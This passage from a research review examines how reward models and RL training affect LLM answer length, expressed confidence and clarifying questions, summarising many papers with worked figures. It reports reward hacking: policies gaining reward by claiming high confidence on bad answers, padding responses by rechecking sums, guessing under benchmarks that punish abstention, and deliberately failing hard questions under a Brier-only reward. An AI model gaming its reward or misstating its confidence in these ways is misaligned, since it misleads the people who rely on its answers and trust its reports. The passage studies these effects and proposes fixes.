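Cai and colleagues use a different kind of pair, in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes. Suppose a rater preferred a worked solution to 3x + 5 = 20 over the answer "x = 5". If the prompt adds "in 20 words or fewer", the worked solution is too long, so the reward model learns to score it lower with that request than without it. The rejected answer, "x = 5", satisfies the request, so the reward model learns to score it higher with the request than without it. Training on both kinds of pair, together with the ordinary ones, teaches the reward model to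 treat length as something a user may ask for.

When the researchers left out either kind, the reward model did little better than an uncorrected one, apparently because it learned that length requests are always bad or always good. With both kinds, accuracy on a length-balanced test set rose from 55.6% to 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 60.9% for ODIN. GPT-4o had rewritten the answers in that test set, so its phrasing may have affected the result. The method deals with explicit length requests, but most people never say how long an answer should be.

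Bu and colleagues try to infer it from the question. Like ODIN, their reward model has a quality head and a length head, but it keeps both and adds a third head that reads only the prompt:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

This correction can give length a large weight when the prompt asks for an explanation and a weight near zero when it asks about garlic. On WebGPT, it was the only correction tested that improved accuracy, raising it to 63.2% from the ordinary reward model's 62.2%. Balancing lowered accuracy to 59.1% and ODIN lowered it to 57.9%. The gain is small, but the drops from the other two methods support the claim that some of the raters' preference for length was worth keeping.

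The weights come from raters' choices, so if raters overvalue length on a whole class of questions, the prompt head will learn that too. The evaluation can't rule this out, because Bu and colleagues divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The labels therefore reflect what raters picked rather than what the question needed.

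### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluations also had to correct for length, because a judge that favours long answers does not reward a model for giving shorter ones. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Developers could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both sets of answers were equally long.

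*RainbowPO* (2024) describes a length-controlled win rate based on a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The win rate is the average prediction over the instructions with the length term removed. If a wordy model wins 65% of comparisons, which is 0.62 in log-odds, and the regression attributes 0.40 of that to length, the remaining 0.22 gives a length-controlled win rate of about 55%.

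According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval's ranking raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The voters may like long answers too, but if they had liked them as much as AlpacaEval's judge did, the correlation should have fallen, so the judge was evidently more biased toward long answers than the voters were.

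Even with this adjustment, developers can improve their results by choosing a favourable length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) told a single trained model to write answers of various lengths, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that variation may be fair, as an answer can be too short to be good. Yuan and colleagues prefer to put the desired length in the instruction, because for many questions nobody can say what the right length is. The regression also has the same problem as ODIN: it accounts only for the number of words, so it removes credit for detail that needed them.

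### How the corrected policies turned out

The table gives the best or main result for each correction with reported lengths before and after. "Ordinary" means training with an uncorrected reward model.

| Correction | Length, ordinary → corrected | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, Stack (Singhal and colleagues) | 257 → 148 tokens | Won 57% against ordinary RLHF |
| Fitted curve, DPO (Zhao and colleagues) | 254 → 174 tokens | Length-controlled win rate 58.6% → 62.2% |
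| Edited pairs, PPO (Kim and colleagues) | 2,048 → 1,118 | Length-controlled win rate 19.0% → 37.2% |
| Requested length, PPO (Cai and colleagues) | 597 → 277 | Win rate on quality 40.3% → 49.3% |
| Weight set by the prompt, PPO (Bu and colleagues) | 261 → 228 tokens | Won 37% and lost 28% against ordinary RLHF |

The rows can't be ranked, because the models, opponents, judges and probably the units of length differ. Within each row, though, the answers became shorter and scored better with the judges. Where the figures are ordinary win rates, as in Singhal et al. and Bu et al., any bias towards length in the judge would have counted against the shorter answers, which makes the improvement more convincing.

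ODIN is missing from the table because Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal lengths. They trained many versions with different settings, plotted judged quality against length, and found that ODIN's best policies scored higher at almost every length. They were also the only researchers here to check their results with people. Eight college students preferred ODIN's answers to answers of similar length from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, though the guidelines they were given listed brevity among the criteria.

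Other teams that compared their own methods with ODIN got widely varying results from it. Cai and colleagues found that it almost halved answer length and improved quality, while Zhao and colleagues found that it shortened DPO answers by only ten tokens. Kim and colleagues' version had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, below the 17.0% of the model before RLHF. Each team presumably put more work into its own method than into its rivals', so the reported margins over ODIN are probably too large. Shorter answers can also have drawbacks that these measures don't capture, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues saw after adding a length penalty.

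### Length growth with automatically checked answers

Answers can also grow longer when the reward comes from a program that checks them rather than from human preferences. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO for this training. The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

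The clearest evidence comes from *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares GRPO with a variant, GSPO, changing only the loss function. Responses became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. The reward was identical, so raters can't have caused the difference.

One likely cause of longer answers is how the loss averages over tokens. Take two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with a total penalty of 1. If the algorithm averages within each answer, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer but only 0.001 in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less. If it instead weights all tokens across both answers equally, the long answer has ten times as much influence on the update as the short one.

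Researchers disagree about whether the problem comes from averaging the loss within each answer or pooling it across answers, which counts every token equally. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* attributes it to averaging, while *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes it to pooling and recommends averaging as the fix. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, also attributes it to pooling. The report found that responses kept growing throughout training, regardless of how hard the questions were. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally.

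Responses can also grow longer because the checker does not take length into account. In an early Ring-Zero setup, the model could keep writing after it had closed its answer. Length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat, until the developers required the response to end where the answer closed. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes a small Llama model that learned to recheck simple sums repeatedly. If the model works out that 3 × 4 is 12 and then verifies it twice more, a checker that scores only the final answer gives it the same reward as if it had stopped at 12. The Llama model also became much less accurate as its responses grew.

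*Residual Advantage* (2026) penalised length only when the answer was correct. Correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while incorrect ones rose to between 9,000 and 12,000. Some gap is expected, because harder problems tend to produce both longer attempts and more failures. But the incorrect responses also grew far more during training, and the reward did not penalise their length. These figures come from a single run.

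More thinking often helps with hard problems, so some of this growth is useful. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares two ways of deciding which tokens deserve credit for a correct answer. The more accurate method's responses averaged 3,275 tokens, compared with 1,208 for GRPO, and the experiments can't show how much of its advantage came from the extra length.

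Training does not always lengthen responses. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), Gemma models wrote longer responses as training went on, because their longer attempts succeeded more often. Qwen models specialised in maths started out repetitive and became more concise. The covariance theorem predicts this difference, since training lengthens answers when the starting model's longer answers receive higher rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank responses almost to nothing, while a rubric-based reward made them grow without limit unless the researchers added a length penalty. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) adds that training with a low maximum length may shorten responses by itself, so researchers can mistakenly attribute that effect to a length penalty.

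The cause of longer responses is harder to identify when the verifier is a language model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, responses to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900 with every verifier the researchers tried. They used no effective KL penalty, which might explain the growth. But the verifiers could also share a bias toward long answers, perhaps acquired from human preferences in their training.

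Much of the text in these experiments is reasoning that a chatbot's user may never see, written before the model's final reply. Checked rewards therefore explain long reasoning better than they explain wordy replies. Because these rewards can lengthen reasoning, a model's total token count is weak evidence of its raters' preferences.

Length penalties in this kind of training can reinforce a worse answer over a better one. Suppose a group contains a good answer of 600 tokens with a quality score of 0.8 and a mediocre one of 200 tokens with a score of 0.6. The average is 0.7, so training reinforces the good answer. Subtracting 0.001 per token changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.4, so training now discourages the good answer and reinforces the mediocre one. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) argues that quality alone should decide whether training reinforces or discourages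 an answer, and that length should affect only how strongly it does so.

Another method, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), multiplies each answer's reward by a factor that depends on how its length compares with the other answers in its group. In many settings, it produced shorter responses and better results than GRPO. A third method compares lengths only among correct answers and favours short ones more strongly when more of the group is correct, so that solutions to easy problems are short and solutions to hard ones can be as long as necessary.

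## Training experiments on expressed confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of confidence: the probability a model assigns to its answer, the confidence score it states when asked, and signals in its behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. For 3x + 5 = 20, a model might give the token "5" a probability of 0.97, rate its confidence at 8 out of 10, and write "I think x is 5". Users see the score and the wording but not the probability. The three don't have to agree, and training can change one without changing the others.

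Most training experiments measure the probability or the stated score, because both are already numbers. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to the hedges that people read.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Here is an example with 20 answers:

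| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

The two bins are the same size, so the calibration error is 20 points, or 0.20.

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence scores informative. This model is right 55% of the time, so if it claimed 55% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model in the example gets 0.55.

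Calibration error can also fall without any change in confidence. A model whose stated confidence is always 100% has an error of 0.5 when 50% of its answers are right and 0.3 when 70% are. Training usually raises accuracy, which can hide an increase in confidence.

One experiment suggests that rewarding confident wording may have little effect on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers and a bonus for words that express certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error of its token probabilities was 0.103, against 0.097 for the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. The training was short, and a longer run might have had a larger effect. The reward also gave a little credit for hedging, and Sahoo did not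 measure whether the answers sounded more certain after training.

### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiments on preference training and stated confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They first compared two public models before and after preference training: a Llama 3 model trained with PPO and a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO. Each version answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards. Five other datasets showed the same pattern.

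Higher confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. Leng and colleagues also trained their own Llama 3 and Mistral models with PPO and tested them on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. But in their table, Llama's calibration error fell in nine of the 12 tests, mainly because the model became more accurate, and most of Mistral's changes were small.

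Llama was also badly overconfident before preference training with PPO. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got only 12.2% right when it had to answer without reasoning, and its calibration error was 0.861, so it must have expressed near-certainty almost every time. After PPO the error was 0.884, so preference training can have added very little. However, the supervised examples might have come from preference-trained models, so human preferences could still have contributed earlier.

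Comparing two versions of PPO gives better evidence. In the ordinary version, the prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to evaluate. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one, so the reward model could influence stated confidence directly. Llama's calibration error was higher in the second version in nine of the 12 tests. On science questions answered without reasoning, it rose from 0.068 to 0.096, and AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so the confidence scores no longer helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's results were mixed.

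### High and low scores on identical answers

To find out what the reward models were rewarding, Leng and colleagues took preference pairs from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the answers. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. They made four comparisons:

| Comparison | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer against rejected answer, no scores | Chosen answer wins |
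| Chosen answer with a low score against rejected answer with a high one | Rejected answer wins much more often than before |
| Chosen answer with a high score against the same answer with a low one | High score wins |
| Rejected answer with a high score against the same answer with a low one | High score wins |

All the reward models tested preferred answers with high confidence scores, some much more strongly than others. The preference was weaker but still present when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score.

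A reward model can reasonably prefer a high confidence score on a good answer. The fault appears in the last comparison, where a high score also raises the reward for an answer that raters had rejected. A policy trained on this reward gains by claiming confidence whether its answer is good or bad, just as it gains by leaving out hedges when the reward model penalises them on wrong answers.

Raters probably didn't teach the reward models this preference directly, because preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out. The models may have generalised from raters' preference for unhedged answers, or from ordinary text, where low ratings tend to go with poor quality. The four comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations.

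### Retraining the reward model

The first remedy, PPO-M, teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence only on good answers. Leng and colleagues made four versions of each preference pair, attaching a high and a low score to both the chosen and the rejected answer. They then trained an existing reward model further with this loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

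If the reward model scores the high-confidence version of each answer 0.5 higher than the low-confidence version, the first term of the loss is −ln sigmoid(0.5), or about 0.47, and the second is −ln sigmoid(−0.5), or about 0.97. The second is larger because the preference for high confidence is wrong for the rejected answer, so training changes that answer's scores more.

The training data included about 2,500 pairs from each of 12 datasets. Where a dataset had quality scores, it included only pairs with a large score difference. Without this filter, both answers to a maths problem might be correct, and the loss would teach the reward model to prefer doubt about a correct answer. After retraining, the reward model favoured low confidence on rejected answers, but its preference for high confidence on chosen answers also weakened, an unwanted side effect.

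The best-known result is for Llama on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the run that used the same prompts and the original reward model, PPO-M lowered calibration error by 6.44 percentage points, from 25.5% to 19.1%, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points, from 74.30% to 77.03%. Ordinary PPO had an accuracy of 73.92%. The test has 1,319 questions, so the accuracy gain could still be chance, and accuracy sometimes fell slightly on other datasets. The improvement in calibration is more convincing because it appeared on most datasets and for both models. But when Llama answered the same problems without reasoning, its calibration error was still 83.9% after PPO-M.

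PPO-M needs no answer key, so it is easy to use on open-ended tasks, but it treats whichever response raters chose as correct. If raters overlook a mistake because the answer sounds authoritative, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in that mistake.

### Adjusting the reward during training

PPO-C, the second remedy, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It first removes the stated confidence from the answer and scores what remains, giving r′. The final reward is

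r = r′ + w(r′ − average)(s − 0.5)

where "average" is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. With an average of 0.8 and w = 2, the value used in the main experiments, the rewards are:

| Reward for the answer alone, r′ | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (above average) | 1.52 | 0.88 |
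| 0.4 (below average) | 0.08 | 0.72 |

High confidence adds 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the reward for the better answer and subtracts the same amount for the worse one. A policy therefore gets a higher reward by expressing high confidence when its answer is better than average and low confidence when it is worse.

On the everyday-knowledge questions, PPO-C reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046 and slightly increased accuracy. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 improved calibration but lowered scores on two tests of general chat quality, including a drop from 14.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard.

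However, the formula does not reward honest intermediate confidence scores. For a given answer, the reward is linear in s, so the policy does best by claiming complete certainty if it expects the answer to score even slightly above average, and no certainty if it expects a score even slightly below. "Above average" is also a poor substitute for "correct", because the average covers different prompts, and a wrong answer to one may score higher than a right answer to another. The good results may therefore depend on stopping training well before the policy reaches the formula's optimum.

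### Overconfidence without human preferences

Preference training doesn't always worsen the calibration of stated confidence. In another experiment, Leng and colleagues took a Mistral model already trained with DPO and gave it more ordinary DPO, using the clearly separated pairs from the calibration data. Its calibration error fell in all 12 tests, though a similar Llama model had mixed results. Adding the PPO-M loss to DPO usually lowered the error further.

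Models can also be overconfident without preference training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and used no reward model or KL penalty. After training, they asked it to state its confidence.

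| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| After training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |

The error fell on HotpotQA because the model became much more accurate, but it rose on six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. The reward didn't use human preferences, so they can't have caused that rise.

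Token probabilities can become overconfident in the same way. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and a reward for correctness. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, the average probability of its answers rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Over five maths benchmarks, the overall calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy improved, but in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the average gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362. For the confidence scores the model stated, calibration error fell even in the overconfident bins. However, their AUROC dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, so they became less useful for spotting mistakes.

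The probabilities rise because the model earns more reward on average when it makes correct answers more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. With an optimisation strength of k = 5 and a reward of 1 for being right, the idealised formula for KL-penalised training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the probability to 99.6%. That confidence is justified on the training question, but the same parameters also produce answers to unfamiliar questions, where the model may become just as certain without becoming as accurate.

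Ma and colleagues offer a proof that, without a term to preserve variety, the best policy gives all its probability to a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, since a policy that split its probability among several correct responses would earn the same reward. But the reward does not favour keeping any probability on responses that turn out to be wrong.

Other parts of post-training may contribute too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's. Pretraining is a less likely source of overconfident probabilities, since GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

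### Benchmarks that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing like this because of how developers grade them.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that admits when it doesn't know will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its criteria might still place "I don't know" below an answer with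 invented details.

Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold, t, into each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then pays on average only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the preprint has 2, apparently by mistake), and 0.9 gives 9. At a threshold of 0.75, a guess that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average, while one that is 80% likely gains 0.2. Stating the threshold matters because otherwise a cautious model can score higher under one penalty and a bold model under another. Kalai and colleagues want these rules in the main benchmarks because a separate test for hallucination would have little influence beside dozens that reward guessing.

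The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about developers is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues did not change a benchmark to see how developers responded, or train two models under different grading rules. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges, since a grader that checks for the right value penalises a model for declining to answer but not for expressing doubt about an answer it gives.

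Human preference could add to the same pressure, since raters mark refusals down heavily. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training with RLHF and DPO made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Rewards for honest confidence

If a reward for correctness alone encourages overconfidence, one solution is to also score the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe.

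The Brier score is a common example. Its penalty is (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the penalties are:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
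| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

When an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, the average penalty is lowest if the model states a confidence of 0.7. More generally, if the probability is p and the model states q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p. This depends on squaring the difference between q and a, where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the penalty were the unsquared distance, it would average 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so the model would be penalised less for exaggerating its confidence.

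The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect score, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success costs 0.21. Damani and colleagues close it by adding a point for correctness:

reward = a − (q − a)²

When the model states its true chance of being right, p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This is above zero unless the model has no chance of being right, and it rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success. The paper proves this for any scoring rule whose penalties are bounded. The result does not hold for the logarithmic score, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

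This reward is closely related to the benchmark proposal. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that averaging the threshold rule over many thresholds gives a reward that favours honest confidence. If thresholds are weighted in proportion to 1 − t, so that low ones count more, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold, the average score is exactly the correctness point minus the Brier penalty.

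### When calibration costs accuracy

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest attempt earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A policy would then do better to fail deliberately on hard questions and report no confidence. Tan and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. These are their accuracy results for a small Qwen 2.5 model, on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed and on difficult maths problems:

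| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | Maths, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with a double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with a single Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

The model stopped giving correct answers when trained with the Brier score alone. The double penalty more than halved accuracy on the hard HotpotQA questions but reduced it less on the easy ones, as the formula predicts. On the maths problems, it eliminated correct answers. Models trained with such rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the single penalty, accuracy stayed within about two points of correctness-only training on every dataset. On another maths dataset, the model trained with the single penalty was also well calibrated, while the one trained only on correctness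 was the most overconfident of those compared.

A reward can lower accuracy even if, in theory, it gives the model no incentive to make deliberate mistakes. With one such reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, accuracy on the easy maths problems fell to 33.1%.

Damani and colleagues also found that their reward slightly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, to 62.1% from 63.0%, while cutting calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On maths, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On datasets unlike the HotpotQA training questions, calibration error was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 from correctness-only training but still large. The model could also be very confident in two contradictory answers to the same question. A version that first imitated 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated after maths training, but its accuracy on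 other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for correctness-only training.

The new reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty did. When the correctness-trained model had to do this analysis before giving a score, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. With the new reward, the error was 0.09 even without the analysis. The analysis also increased the average response length from 113 tokens to 249, so better calibration can come with longer responses.

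Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, accuracy was 32.8%, against 40.0% for a correctness-trained model that also had to state its confidence. Over all five maths benchmarks, the gap was 0.9 points, or 3.9 points against a correctness-trained model that did not have to state its confidence. On one coding benchmark, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

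They attribute the loss to a conflict between two updates to the same parameters. When a model is overconfident, training for accuracy shifts probability towards answers it already rates as likely, which raises confidence, while training for calibration tries to lower it. This doesn't contradict the theorem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which describes the best policy, not how easily training can reach it. But for the calibration update, the derivation includes only changes in confidence. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the derivation probably overstates the conflict.

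Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the answer tokens for correctness and the confidence-score tokens for calibration. The target for the score combines the answer's correctness with the share of correct answers in its group. DCPO had a calibration error of 0.128 and an average accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 60.4% for ordinary GRPO. When the two rewards were not separated, accuracy was 57.3% and the calibration error was 0.258.

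DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target. Tan and colleagues note that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight and 70% of the group's answers are right. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right minimises its expected penalty by stating 0.85, which overstates its 70% accuracy. A target based only on the group's accuracy would avoid this problem but would be the same for every answer in the group.

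All these rewards need an answer that a program or judge can mark right or wrong, and they train a number that the model gives alongside it. None of the experiments measured whether the answer's wording also changed. A model could write "x is definitely 5" and then report a confidence of 0.6. Developers' reports give little information about how well either the wording or the number signals confidence in released models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

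## Clarifying questions and partial answers

A clarifying question, like a hint, is useful only for what follows it, so it is at a disadvantage when raters judge a single reply. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) includes the ambiguous question "Who played Annie?" Different actresses played the role in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. If 50% of the people who ask mean the 1982 version, 30% mean the 2014 one and 20% mean the 1999 one, an assistant that names the 1982 actress serves half of them. An assistant that asks which version they mean can serve everyone if it then answers correctly, but each person has to take an extra turn.

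Now suppose raters compare these two replies without seeing what follows. A rater who has the 1982 version in mind will choose the direct answer, because it is correct and complete, while the question gives no information about who played Annie. If raters' interpretations varied as users' do, and everyone with another version in mind chose the question, the two replies would tie, even though the question eventually serves twice as many people. But raters often judge prompts that someone else wrote, and they may all assume the most common meaning, in which case the direct answer would win every comparison.

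Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants often guess what a user means instead of asking because raters judge responses without seeing the next turn of the conversation. Adding more raters wouldn't help, since they wouldn't see that turn either.

### Raters' choices between advice and questions

It is less certain that raters mark clarifying questions down. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They used a small neural network to find the features on which pairs of answers most often differ, had a language model describe these features, and estimated each one's effect on raters' choices after adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised an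 answer's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14 points.

Seven points is roughly the difference between winning 46.5% and 53.5% of comparisons. By the idealised formula, at k = 5, a model that initially asked a clarifying question in half of such cases would end up asking in a third. But the 7 points are a correlation, and the network received only the answers, so it couldn't distinguish needless questions from those the request called for.

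That distinction seems to matter. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters write the prompts and know what they meant. GPT-4 Turbo rated the replies on 29 properties. For 459 prompts with unclear intent, helping to clarify the user's intent was among the three properties that voters favoured most, although they disliked replies that admitted a model's limits. A reply might clarify intent without asking anything, for example by saying which meaning it assumes, so this result doesn't directly show that voters favoured questions. Still, raters may dislike questions on average but welcome them when a request is unclear.

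### Models and people in the same conversations

In linguistics, grounding is what speakers do to check that they understand each other. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of grounding. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant. A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding. If a question sounds awkward with "OK" in front of it, it is probably a clarifying question rather than a follow-up question.

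The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person acts as a supporter, an English teacher or a persuader. For each of that person's messages, they had GPT-3.5 write a replacement using only the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. The table shows how often each act appeared, with GPT-3.5 first and people second.

| | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
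|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 10.8% / 27.9% | 11.6% / 12.0% | 1.7% / 8.2% |
| Acknowledgements | 1.1% / 12.9% | 5.7% / 16.6% | 1.8% / 6.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 0% / 3.1% | 0.6% / 3.8% | 0% / 0.3% |

GPT-3.5 almost never asked a clarifying question, but people didn't ask many either. In the English lessons, it asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers. The acknowledgement figures partly reflect length, because a message counted only if it did nothing but acknowledge. "I understand" followed by advice did not count. The paper's headline figure, that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain these acts, is higher than the table implies. It is based on a 64.3% fall in follow-up questions, whereas the average fall in the table is about half.

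To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, repeating the emotional support test at ten points in each stage. They measured how far the model used each act in the same places as the human supporter, corrected for chance. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on this agreement. During DPO, agreement declined for all three acts, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.89.

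In this run, the rates moved in different directions between the supervised model and the DPO model, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that preference training makes models ask less. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. The timing of all three got worse. Part of that decline may be an artefact, because DPO started from the supervised checkpoint with the highest agreement, and chance had probably raised that checkpoint's score slightly.

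The preferences in that run were synthetic, and the preferred answers contained a question less often than the rejected ones (13.8% against 18.4%). A dataset can therefore discourage questions even when no human rater has chosen against them. Llama 7B models trained on human preference data also got worse. With PPO, the rate of the three acts fell by 7.0% on average and agreement fell by 39.0%. With DPO, the declines were 12.1% and 42.5%.

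Prompting can easily make a model ask more questions. Instructions to ask questions and acknowledge feelings raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate. The model's agreement with people on follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people, but its agreement on clarifying questions fell to slightly below chance.

### Judging a reply by its second turn

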